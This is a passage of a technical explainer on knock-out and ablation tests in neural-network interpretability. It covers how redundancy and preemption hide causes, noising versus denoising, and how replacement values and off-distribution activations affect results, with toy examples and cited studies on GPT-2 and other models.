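# Knock-out tests of redundant and divergent representations in neural networks

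## What a knock-out test is, and how redundancy hides causes from it

In a knock-out test, an experimenter replaces the activity of one part of a trained neural network with a value that should not carry that part's information, runs the rest of the network as usual, and measures how the output changes. The term comes from genetics, where biologists disable a gene to learn what it does. Machine-learning papers more often write "ablation", and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats "knockout" and "ablation" as names for one kind of intervention. Such tests are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

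If removing part of a network destroys a behaviour, the experimenter has some reason to think the part was involved in it. A surviving behaviour is weaker evidence that the part was not involved. The part may be unused, or it may be used while another part carries the same information or takes over its function after the removal. Removing one part at a time can give the same null result in all of these cases.

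### Parts, directions and the score

Most experiments in this literature use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. They change with every input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. The residual stream at each token position is a running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to. The components that add to it are attention heads, which copy information from one position to another, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately through a bank of neurons.

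Heads, MLP layers and neurons are physical parts, in the sense that we can identify the weights that make them up. A direction, by contrast, is a vector in the space of activations along which a concept is hypothesized to vary. For example, singular nouns might lie towards one end and plural nouns towards the other. Many components can write along the same direction.

To find out whether activations contain a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from an activation vector. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, probed the language model BERT for whether a word is singular or plural. Their probe computes σ(θ·r + c), where r is an activation vector of 768 numbers, θ is a learned direction, c is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a probability. A successful probe shows only that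 a classifier can read the information. Lasri and colleagues therefore distinguish a spurious encoding, which a probe can find but which plays no part in the model's predictions, from a functional encoding, which the predictions depend on. To tell them apart, they remove the encoding. If this harms a task that needs the concept, such as choosing between "goes" and "go" after a singular subject, the encoding was functional.

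The test also needs a score. A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next token. The logit difference, or margin, is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this score over the alternatives when the results differ. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as the machinery that predicts that some name comes next, cancels out. The score also suits the architecture, because the residual stream is a sum and the logit difference is a linear function of that sum (up to a normalisation step). A component that adds a fixed vector to the stream therefore adds a fixed amount to the score. However, the difference can shrink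 because the correct answer's logit fell or because the wrong one's rose, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

### Four networks with two parts

If every component simply added its share to the score, knock-out tests would be easy to read. Removing two parts would cost exactly what removing each of them costs, added up. The departure from that expectation has a standard measure, the pairwise interaction. Write Δ(S) for the drop in the score when the experimenter removes the set of parts S. Then

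I(a, b) = Δ({a, b}) − Δ({a}) − Δ({b}).

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) both use this formula on real language models. It is easiest to understand in networks small enough to work out by hand. The networks here have two components, a and b, which each equal 1 when active and 0 when removed.

In the first network, the output is a + b, which is 2. Removing either part lowers the output by 1 and removing both lowers it by 2, so the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

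Now let the output be the product a × b, which acts as a logical AND, so it is 1 when both parts are active and 0 otherwise. When both are active, removing either a or b lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

With the maximum of a and b, the output is again 1, but the logic is OR. Either part alone keeps the output at 1, so removing just one has no effect, and removing both lowers the output by 1. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

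In the last network, component b is a standby for a. Component b has its own input that would drive it to 1, but a suppresses it, so b = 1 − a unless the experimenter intervenes on b directly. The output is a + b. In the intact network, a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is 1. Removing a lets b rise to 1, so the output stays at 1. Removing b changes nothing, because b is already 0. Removing both reduces the output to 0.

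| Network | Output | Value of b when intact | Cost of removing a | Cost of removing b | Cost of removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | a + b = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | a × b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | max(a, b) = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Preemption | a + b = 1, with a suppressing b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

An experimenter who removes parts one at a time from the OR network would conclude that neither a nor b matters, although the output depends entirely on them. Removing both together corrects that mistake, but it doesn't show which of the last two networks the experimenter has, because their removal results are the same in every column. The two networks differ only in the value of b before anything is removed.

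Pairwise interactions can also miss redundancy. If the OR network has a third copy of the same part, removing any one or two copies has an effect of 0, and removing all three has an effect of 1. Every pairwise interaction is therefore 0, as it would be for three parts that do nothing. Gong and colleagues extend the measure to larger sets with an alternating sum, which for three parts is the effect of removing all three, minus the three pair effects, plus the three single effects. In this example the sum is 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the third-order interaction detects the redundancy. However, the number of removals grows quickly, because a set of n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards, have more than 10⁴³.

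In this literature, "redundancy" can refer to joint damage that is either smaller or larger than the sum of the separate damages. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from single cells. It reports that removing features together does less damage than their separate effects predict, with a ratio of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. It calls this redundancy on the ground that features from the same biological pathway carry overlapping information, so removing another one does little further damage. The AND network in the table shows the same pattern, with joint damage smaller than the sum. When redundancy means that one part can stand in for another, the joint damage is larger than the sum.

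### Overdetermination and preemption

The last two networks match cases that philosophers of causation have long studied. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses a stock example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks arrive together, and the bottle breaks. Either rock would have been enough. This is overdetermination, and it corresponds to the OR network. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and Billy's passes through empty air, but Billy's would have broken the bottle had Suzy not thrown. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and keeps the other from acting.

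The simplest test of causation, the but-for test, fails in both cases. It checks whether the outcome would still have occurred without the candidate cause, and a single knock-out is a but-for test on a network. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a solution proposed by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, which is to change the candidate cause while holding some other variables fixed at their actual values. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) sets out a version in which a set of variables is a cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred, if changing those variables while holding some others at their actual values would undo it, and if no smaller set passes the same test.

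We can apply this definition to the toy networks, taking "the output is at least 1" as the outcome. In the preemption network, removing a while holding b at its actual value of 0 drops the output to 0, so a alone is a cause. Component b is not a cause, because it is already at 0 and can only be raised. In the OR network, removing a while holding b at its actual value of 1 changes nothing. The smallest set that passes is the pair, so a and b are jointly a cause. The definition therefore separates the two networks, but it requires b's value before any intervention, which removals do not provide.

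Dyrkolbotn raises a difficulty that also applies to networks. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, both women are causes of Bob's death under Halpern's definition. If Julie could also have given nothing, only Julie is a cause. So whether Jane is a cause depends on what Julie could have done instead, even though Jane does the same thing in both cases. In a knock-out test, the experimenter sets the alternative by choosing the replacement value, so the causes the test identifies depend partly on that choice.

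### Mueller's argument

Mueller uses these puzzles to criticize much of interpretability research. Most methods meant to find causes in networks are counterfactual, meaning that researchers change an activation and see whether the output changes. Such methods miss a cause when an equally good substitute is acting alongside it, and he argues that networks contain many substitutes. The neurons of an MLP layer act simultaneously, and some of them are likely to have similar effects. Engineers can also prune networks, or train smaller ones to imitate them, without losing much performance, which would be hard if every part were indispensable. So methods that remove one component at a time probably find fewer of the real causes than their users suppose.

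His mechanism is saturation. As an illustration, suppose that a downstream unit responds to its total input x along an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(x−3)), and that each of two neurons contributes 6. The unit's output is almost exactly 1 with both neurons active, 0.953 with one, and 0.047 with neither, so it behaves like an OR gate even though it contains no logic gate. Removing one neuron lowers the output by about 0.047, while removing both lowers it by about 0.95, twenty times as much.

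Effects in a neural network can vary in degree, so knocking out a redundant cause may still have a small effect, as it does in the example. But Mueller notes that researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds an arbitrary threshold, and a threshold of 0.05 would exclude both neurons. He also argues that missing even a few causes matters. If networks encode some kinds of concept more redundantly than others, researchers are especially likely to miss those kinds, and their picture of the network will be skewed as well as incomplete.

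Mueller concedes, though, that when he wrote, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. He also thought that several causes of one effect usually add up, which leaves each of them visible. The evidence for preemption was stronger, since researchers had already found attention heads that take over when others fail, a case of self-repair. Gong and colleagues measured this in the best-known example, the heads of GPT-2 small that supply "Mary" in the prompt about the store. Removing the three main heads lowers the margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, while removing them together with eight known backups does 1.9 times the damage of the separate removals added up, a large positive interaction. The drop of 0.28 also matters, because it shows that the backups don't compensate fully. Compensation in real networks tends to be incomplete, unlike in the toy network, where the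 standby compensates perfectly and *a* looks useless. This is why Mueller can say that an ordinary ablation finds the preempting cause and misses only the one in reserve.

Yavuz tested how often neurons interact in three small language models, using two-step questions such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, he overwrote 12 selected neurons with their values from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step. Few pairs departed from additivity by more than his threshold: 4 of 726 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 726 in Llama-3.2-1B and 11 of 660 in Gemma-3-1B. This suggests that one-at-a-time testing misses few interactions among neurons that already look important on their own. The result doesn't show how many redundant pairs the selection missed, because he chose the neurons by their individual effects, six by direct measurement and six by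 a gradient estimate, and a member of a perfect OR pair scores zero on both.

He also found that two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer by themselves, in 3 of the 10 Qwen questions whose answer the full group flips, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. It is tempting to call that redundancy. In terms of the table it is closer to AND, since interfering with either subset is enough to break the answer, whereas in an OR network either part is enough to keep it. (The overwriting also pushed the models towards the intermediate answer, so it was more than a removal.)

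### Noising and denoising

So far every test has started from a working network and damaged it. An experimenter can also start from a failing run and repair it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the two procedures with a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome"), and a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in" (answer "Paris"). The experimenter runs both and saves the activations. Noising means running the clean prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run, and checking whether the model still answers "Rome". Denoising means running the corrupted prompt again, replacing one activation with its clean value, and checking whether the model now answers "Rome". A knock-out belongs with noising because it also tests whether damaging a component breaks the behavior.

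Noising and denoising can find different components. Noising tests whether a component is necessary when everything else works, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else has failed. Suppose a = b = 0 in the corrupted run of each toy network. In the OR network, restoring either a or b alone brings the output back to 1, so denoising finds both parts, while noising found neither. In the AND network, restoring either one alone leaves the output at 0 because the other is still 0, so denoising finds neither part, while noising finds both. In the sum network, both methods find both parts.

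Chen and colleagues generalise this into a claim about circuits, the subnetworks that interpretability researchers extract to explain a behaviour. They analyse a circuit as a combination of AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. They prove that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but that of the two methods only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. To check this, they built each gate from two attention heads and a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If each head contributes 1 and x is the sum of their outputs, then ReLU(x − 1) is an AND gate, which outputs 1 when both heads are present (x = 2) and 0 when either is removed. Similarly, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one head is present (x = 1 or 2) and 0 when both are removed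 (x = 0).

The same gates show how particular search methods fail. When a greedy search under noising removes the first head of the OR gate, the output doesn't change, so the search discards that head for good. Removing the second head then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps it. The search finds only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them. A method that estimates effects from gradients discards both heads, because the OR curve is flat at x = 2 and the estimated effect of each head is zero. These failures matter in practice because most circuit-discovery methods rely on noising.

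Running both procedures makes it possible to sort connections by gate type. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. Chen and colleagues tested this rule on GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing one connection had about as much effect as removing two. For ADDER gates, removing two had much more effect than removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect, but this partly follows from the rule itself, which assigns a connection to an OR gate only if noising failed to find it.

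The functions of the connected heads provide better evidence. Earlier research had identified what many heads do in this task. The OR gates took their inputs almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as one would expect of interchangeable parts, while the AND gates took theirs mostly from heads with different functions. The sorting rule did not require this pattern. The rule does depend on the two circuits being the same size. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, the rule misclassifies some ADDER connections as AND, so Chen and colleagues have both procedures keep the same number.

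Denoising can also miss parts of a circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising finds the two words, the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head does not help while "Peace" is still corrupted, and restoring the neuron is enough by itself because its clean value already includes the effects of the earlier steps.

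Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The comparison holds for removals but not for denoising. In the preemption network, restoring a in the corrupted run brings the output back. Restoring b does not, because the value copied in from the clean run is 0. So denoising finds a and misses the standby, b, whereas in a true OR gate it finds both. An experimenter who already has two candidates can use this difference to tell overdetermination from preemption, though the test amounts to checking whether b was active in the intact network. Mueller also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components. Setting b to 1 in the corrupted run would show what it can do.

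Finding the candidates is harder. Gong and colleagues prove that while the main component is in place, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient, and null result on removal as an irrelevant component. They address this by removing the main component before testing the others.

### Two senses of "divergence"

Work on these tests uses the word "divergent" in two unrelated ways. A trained network has divergent encodings when it encodes one concept in more than one way and different inputs or computations use those encodings separately, so the encodings can disagree. For example, Lasri and colleagues found that BERT relies on separate subspaces for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses "divergent representations" to mean activations that an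 intervention creates and that the network would not produce on natural inputs. "Off-distribution activity" is a clearer name for those. Such activity can cause a test for divergent encodings to go wrong.

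## Choosing what to remove and what to put in its place

Before running a knock-out test, the experimenter must choose which part of the network to remove and which value to put in its place. Either choice can turn a large effect into a null result, so a finding such as "the model does not need this feature" means little until we know both choices.

### Heads, layers and neurons

Physical parts are the easiest to remove because the architecture defines where they begin and end. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces head removal to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed BERT's 144 attention heads and found that most contributed little to accuracy. Testing each head in a network with L layers and H heads per layer takes L × H tests, which is feasible. Neurons are far more numerous. The models compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani,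 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

When removing an attention head, it is easy to zero the wrong values. An attention layer computes each head's output separately, then multiplies all of them by a projection matrix, which mixes them into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. No slice of that vector belongs to a single head, so the zeroing has to happen before the projection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used a simple copying task to compare a naive implementation with a corrected one that zeroes before the projection. The head effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

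Li and Subramani tested what changes when the experimenter moves from large parts to small ones. For each of six tasks, they scored every part on 1,000 examples and defined the task's circuit as the parts that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of them. With heads and MLP blocks as the parts, this circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the top-ranked parts of a single example. With neurons it covered 3.9%. They then zeroed each circuit and compared the damage to its own task with the average damage from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. For heads and blocks the difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, and for neurons it was 29.4. (A second scoring method gave 5.4 and 26.8.)

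So heads and MLP blocks recur from example to example but are not specific to the task, while neurons are specific to it but rarely recur. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts common to all six circuits were whole MLP blocks, each of which contains thousands of neurons that may do unrelated work. Removing a block can therefore show that a task needs something inside it without showing that the task needs the concept under study. The result can also depend on the size of the parts removed. On the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, removing the circuit of heads and blocks clearly hurt accuracy, while removing the circuit of neurons left it unchanged.

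### Directions and subspaces

A concept need not coincide with any head or neuron. If many components write along one direction, the experimenter can leave them all in place and delete what they write. Let x be an activation vector and r a vector of length 1 that points along the direction. The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r, so the formula

x' = x − (x·r)r

subtracts exactly that part and leaves everything at right angles to r as it was. For example, if x = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then x·r = 7 and x' = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new vector has no extent along r, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

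This sets the amount along r to zero, which may be an unusual amount. A variant restores the average. If μ is the mean activation vector over some set of inputs, then

x' = x − (x·r)r + (μ·r)r

gives every input the same, typical amount along r. With μ = (3, 4), the example becomes (0.8, −0.6) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the same operation as μ + p(x − μ), where p is the projection that deletes the part along r. Setting μ to zero gives back the plain formula.

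To remove a subspace, the experimenter picks vectors of length 1 that span it and are at right angles to one another, then subtracts the part of x along each. If two of the vectors overlapped, subtracting along each separately would remove their common part twice. Removing one direction often leaves a concept readable, and concept erasure methods address this problem. The removal also affects only what earlier components have written, so later components can write along r again unless the experimenter repeats the removal at every layer.

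In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) found a case in which the answer depends on the level. He trained a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters. In each MLP layer, a quarter of the parameters go to units that take two quantities A and B, each between 0 and 1, and output A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). One unit in the first layer separates frequent tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words such as "Nintendo". From its activations, a reader would take it for the model's function-word detector.

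Deleting that unit's output, or flipping its B, changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. (Nats measure differences in the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0.001 nats is a change of about 0.1% in the probability.) Oskin then removed the direction that separates function words from content words from the first layer's whole output. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction, and the damage was 1.6 times as large at function words as elsewhere. For a second unit, which marks sentence boundaries, removing the direction did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one. He argues that training spreads a feature over many carriers, so no single unit is necessary and experimenters who remove units will systematically underestimate the feature.

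The explanation is plausible, but the ratio of 148 overstates the evidence for it. The ratio doesn't measure the absolute size of the damage, and a random direction is an easy comparison to beat. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length. The direction that separates commas from nouns probably captures much more, so part of the ratio may reflect how much activity Oskin removed rather than which concept that activity carried. Removing a direction with equally large activity but an unrelated meaning would have been a stricter test.

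In the same model, zeroing the logic units in the first layer alone raised the loss by 2.23 nats, while zeroing them in any one deeper layer raised it only a little. The single-layer increases add up to about 3.5 nats, but zeroing the logic units in every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16, a positive interaction of about 1.7. The deeper layers can therefore partly compensate for one another. However, removing equally many ordinary units, picked at random in every layer, raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint damage comes from removing that many units of any kind.

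### Sparse-autoencoder features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to separate the overlap. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Its decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions,

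x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

usually plus a constant vector. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the f values, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Each direction, together with its f value, is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the inputs on which it is active.

Removing feature i means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from x. This usually differs from removing the direction dᵢ, because other features' directions may partly overlap with dᵢ, and the subtraction leaves their contributions along dᵢ in place. When fᵢ is zero, the subtraction changes nothing. Removing the feature is more selective than removing the direction, but it depends on the autoencoder dividing up the activation in the same way as the network that uses it.

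In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) applied the method to GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. He trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the residual stream at layer 9, at the last token of 2,000 prompts built from 16 names. About 87 features were active at a time, and the autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variance. Every name had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer (average activation 30 to 52) and nearly inactive when it was the repeated name (0 to 7).

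Removing one of these features lowered the margin by 0.67 on average on prompts whose answer was that feature's name, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Removing the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the task but are not necessary for it, and that the network has redundant pathways.

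The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the joint removal is weaker evidence for redundancy than it looks. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names, so on most prompts at most one of them has much effect. If removing each one lowers the margin by 0.67 on a sixteenth of the prompts, removing all ten should lower the average margin by about 0.42. The measured fall was 0.39. Removing ten features at once was therefore close to running ten single removals on different prompts, and it didn't test whether any one name is represented more than once. The percentage of correct answers is also an insensitive measure here, since a margin near 3.7 can fall by 0.67 and stay well above zero. Removing the first feature lowered the percentage to 98.4%, and removing more did not change it.

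Munigety's other measurements are better evidence that information about the names survives elsewhere. The fifteen features account for only 31% of the variance, so the remaining 69% could also carry such information. When he tried names outside the original sixteen, the dominant features were not among the ten most selective. They were three others, including one that responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate alike. These more general features were not selected by his ranking, but if they also respond to the original names, they are good candidates for where the remaining information is held.

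His results also give a reason not to choose targets by how selectively they respond. Among the ten features, a small sample, selectivity and causal effect had a correlation of −0.56. The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, yet removing it had an effect of only 0.34. The feature for Jane had a ratio of 19, and removing it had an effect of 1.16. Rewording the prompts also more than halved the average effect of removal, although the features remained active.

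Li and Subramani repeated their comparison on Gemma-2-2B with features from existing autoencoders. The features were about as specific to their tasks as neurons were and recurred from example to example only slightly more often, so features do not combine the advantages of large and small parts.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

When experimenters remove part of a network, they must put another value in its place, because the later layers need a number there. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage the replacement can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the network was using. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the prompt as a different one or gives the later layers a combination of signals that no training input produced (a case of off-distribution activity). A knock-out test is meant to measure the effect of deletion,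 but its score also includes the effect of spoofing.

**Zero ablation** sets the part's activity to 0. It assumes that 0 carries no information, which is reasonable if the part's activity normally varies around 0. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this assumption on grammar tests in seven models by comparing the damage from zeros with the damage from mean values. In the five models whose mean activations were almost zero, the two kinds of damage correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The low correlation in GPT-2 matters for the whole subject because much of the evidence on redundancy comes from GPT-2 small.

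*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on a given input into its average output and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers rely on the average as a fixed offset, zeroing a head can break the model's performance on a task even when the head contributes nothing specific to that task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that circuits extracted under zero ablation had to include more components to keep their performance, as we would expect if zeroing makes irrelevant components look necessary.

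**Mean ablation** replaces the activity with its average over a reference set of inputs. This assumes that the average is neutral, which depends on the reference set. Suppose an experimenter studies grammatical number using only sentences with plural subjects. The average activity then encodes "plural", so a part that supplies the number could look dispensable because its replacement supplies it too. Mean ablation can also be too mild to separate the parts under study from others. *Thinking Sparks!* tried several versions, found that they often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, and kept zero ablation. It therefore treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

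**Resample ablation** replaces a part's activity with its activity on another input, chosen at random. This has an advantage over using zero or the mean, because the part really produces the inserted value. But the value also carries information from the other input. On the Mary-and-John task, a value from a prompt about Anna and Tom may promote "Anna", and the margin then falls partly because of the inserted value. The result also varies between random draws.

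None of the three replacements depends on the current prompt, and Li and Janson call such methods total ablations. Copying the activity from a matched prompt, as in the noising tests on the Colosseum and the Louvre, is a partial ablation because the replacement depends on the prompt. Partial ablation of this kind spoofs less, since the two prompts share most of their words, but it can also leave useful information in place.

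**Optimal ablation**, Li and Janson's own proposal, uses a constant a* that makes the damaged network's predictions as close as possible, on average, to the intact network's. They find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No total ablation can do less damage than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants too, so by definition they cannot beat the best one. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the damage done by many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest value. Since a* carries no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do, they attribute all of the extra damage under other methods to spoofing.

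On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, that extra damage was large. For the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this argument, about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation of a typical component, and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation, was an artefact of the replacement. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to that of matched-prompt replacement, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling.

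The method has weaknesses as a test for redundancy. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may not eliminate spoofing, because every constant may carry some information. It can also hide a real contribution in the same way as a lopsided mean, since a constant that promotes the most common answer will do well if most test prompts have that answer. And the best constant for one part depends on what else the experimenter has removed, so measuring the interaction between two parts requires a new search for the constants used in the joint removal. Reusing the constants from the single removals would inflate the joint damage and could make independent parts look redundant.

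The replacement value does not always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Replacing them with zeros lowered the score by 40.6 points, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3, a difference within the spread between repeated runs. Replacing five random heads with zeros lowered it by about 6. Li and Subramani also reran their comparison of large and small parts with means instead of zeros and reached the same conclusions. An effect that persists when the replacement changes is much safer to interpret than one measured only with zeros.

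### Replacement values as doses

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They studied how language models judge whether a statement is true or false, using pairs of statements that differ only in the fact they assert. Take a neuron that helps to tell the two apart. Let m be the midpoint of its activations on the two prompts of a pair, and let Δ be its activation on the partner prompt minus its activation on the current one. Replacing the neuron's activation with a value v then amounts to a dose of

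λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of −1 gives the neuron its partner's activation, which fully reverses the signal. A dose of 0 sets the activation to the midpoint between the two, where the signal supports neither answer. Doses between −1 and +1 keep the activation within the pair's natural range.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, so m = 5. For the first prompt, Δ = 4 − 6 = −2, and zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × (5 − 0)/(−2) = −5. For the second, Δ = 6 − 4 = +2, and the dose is +5. Zero ablation therefore neutralises neither prompt. It moves the first prompt's activation five times as far below the midpoint as the second prompt's original activation, and it exaggerates the second prompt's own signal fivefold. The neuron's value is now 0 on both prompts, so it can no longer distinguish them. In Li and Janson's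 terms the deletion is complete, but both prompts now look like extreme examples of the second kind.

| Replacement value | Dose for the prompt with activation 6 | Dose for the prompt with activation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −5 | +5 |
| 5 (mean of a balanced reference set) | 0 | 0 |
| 5.8 (mean of a set with nine 6s for every 4) | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 6 (resampled from a prompt like the first) | +1 | −1 |
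| 4 (resampled from a prompt like the second) | −1 | +1 |

In the third row, where the reference set is lopsided, mean ablation leaves four-fifths of the signal in place for the common kind of prompt, so the neuron would look less important than it is. Ahmad and colleagues derive the general rule that the average dose is 2q − 1, where q is the fraction of the reference set that belongs to the same class as the current prompt.

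A balanced set fixes this on average but not for every pair, because pairs have different midpoints and the formula divides by Δ. For example, suppose a pair has activations 5.1 and 4.9 and the reference mean is 4.5. The replacement is only 0.5 below the midpoint, but the dose for the first prompt is 2 × 0.5/(−0.2) = −5, as strong as zero ablation in the example above. In the experiments, mean ablation reached doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

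Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose of roughly +1, which leaves the signal unchanged, or −1, which reverses it, with equal probability. The average over many draws may look like a moderate removal even though hardly any single run produced one. If every draw were exactly +1 or −1, the variance of the dose would be 1, but Ahmad and colleagues measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48.

They use the scale to set doses deliberately and measure how later counterweights respond. For a plain knock-out, they suggest substituting the pair's own midpoint, which always gives a dose of 0. This is a partial ablation, because the midpoint differs from pair to pair and retains whatever the two prompts have in common. It can test whether the model uses this neuron's signal about truth, but not whether the model needs the neuron at all. The method also requires matched pairs and a concept with two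 values. Ahmad and colleagues show that with three or more classes, a replacement no longer has a single dose, because its strength depends on which later component receives it.

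## Checking whether the removal pushes the network into unnatural states

Even an ordinary replacement value can create off-distribution activity, because later layers receive it together with the activations the experimenter left unchanged, and ordinary inputs may never produce that combination. The output then shows how the network handles an unfamiliar state, which can mislead a researcher who wants to know how it normally works.

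### How valid parts combine into an invalid state

Grant and colleagues use a geometric example to prove that combining coordinates from natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre of the disc, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, so both are natural. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, from the centre, so it lies outside the disc.

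They also prove that the problem affects every convex shape (one without dents or holes) except boxes whose sides run parallel to the axes. Those boxes are exempt because each coordinate can take any value in its range, regardless of the others.

The problem is particularly bad when the removed part is redundant. If two coordinates carry exact copies of a quantity x, every natural activation has the form (x, x). Suppose x averages 0 over the data. On an input where x = 1, mean ablation of the first copy gives (0, 1), which no natural input produces because the copies disagree. Removing one of two exact copies therefore almost always creates off-distribution activity, and the experimenter has to find out whether it affects the conclusion.

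### How far three common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in language models, using three methods. They applied mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts, at four token positions in each layer. They also replaced 2,000 activations at layer 25 of the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Finally, they examined 1,000 activations altered by distributed alignment search (DAS) in a model with 7 billion parameters. DAS learns which part of an activation to copy from one input to another, so that the network behaves as if one variable in a proposed causal model had changed.

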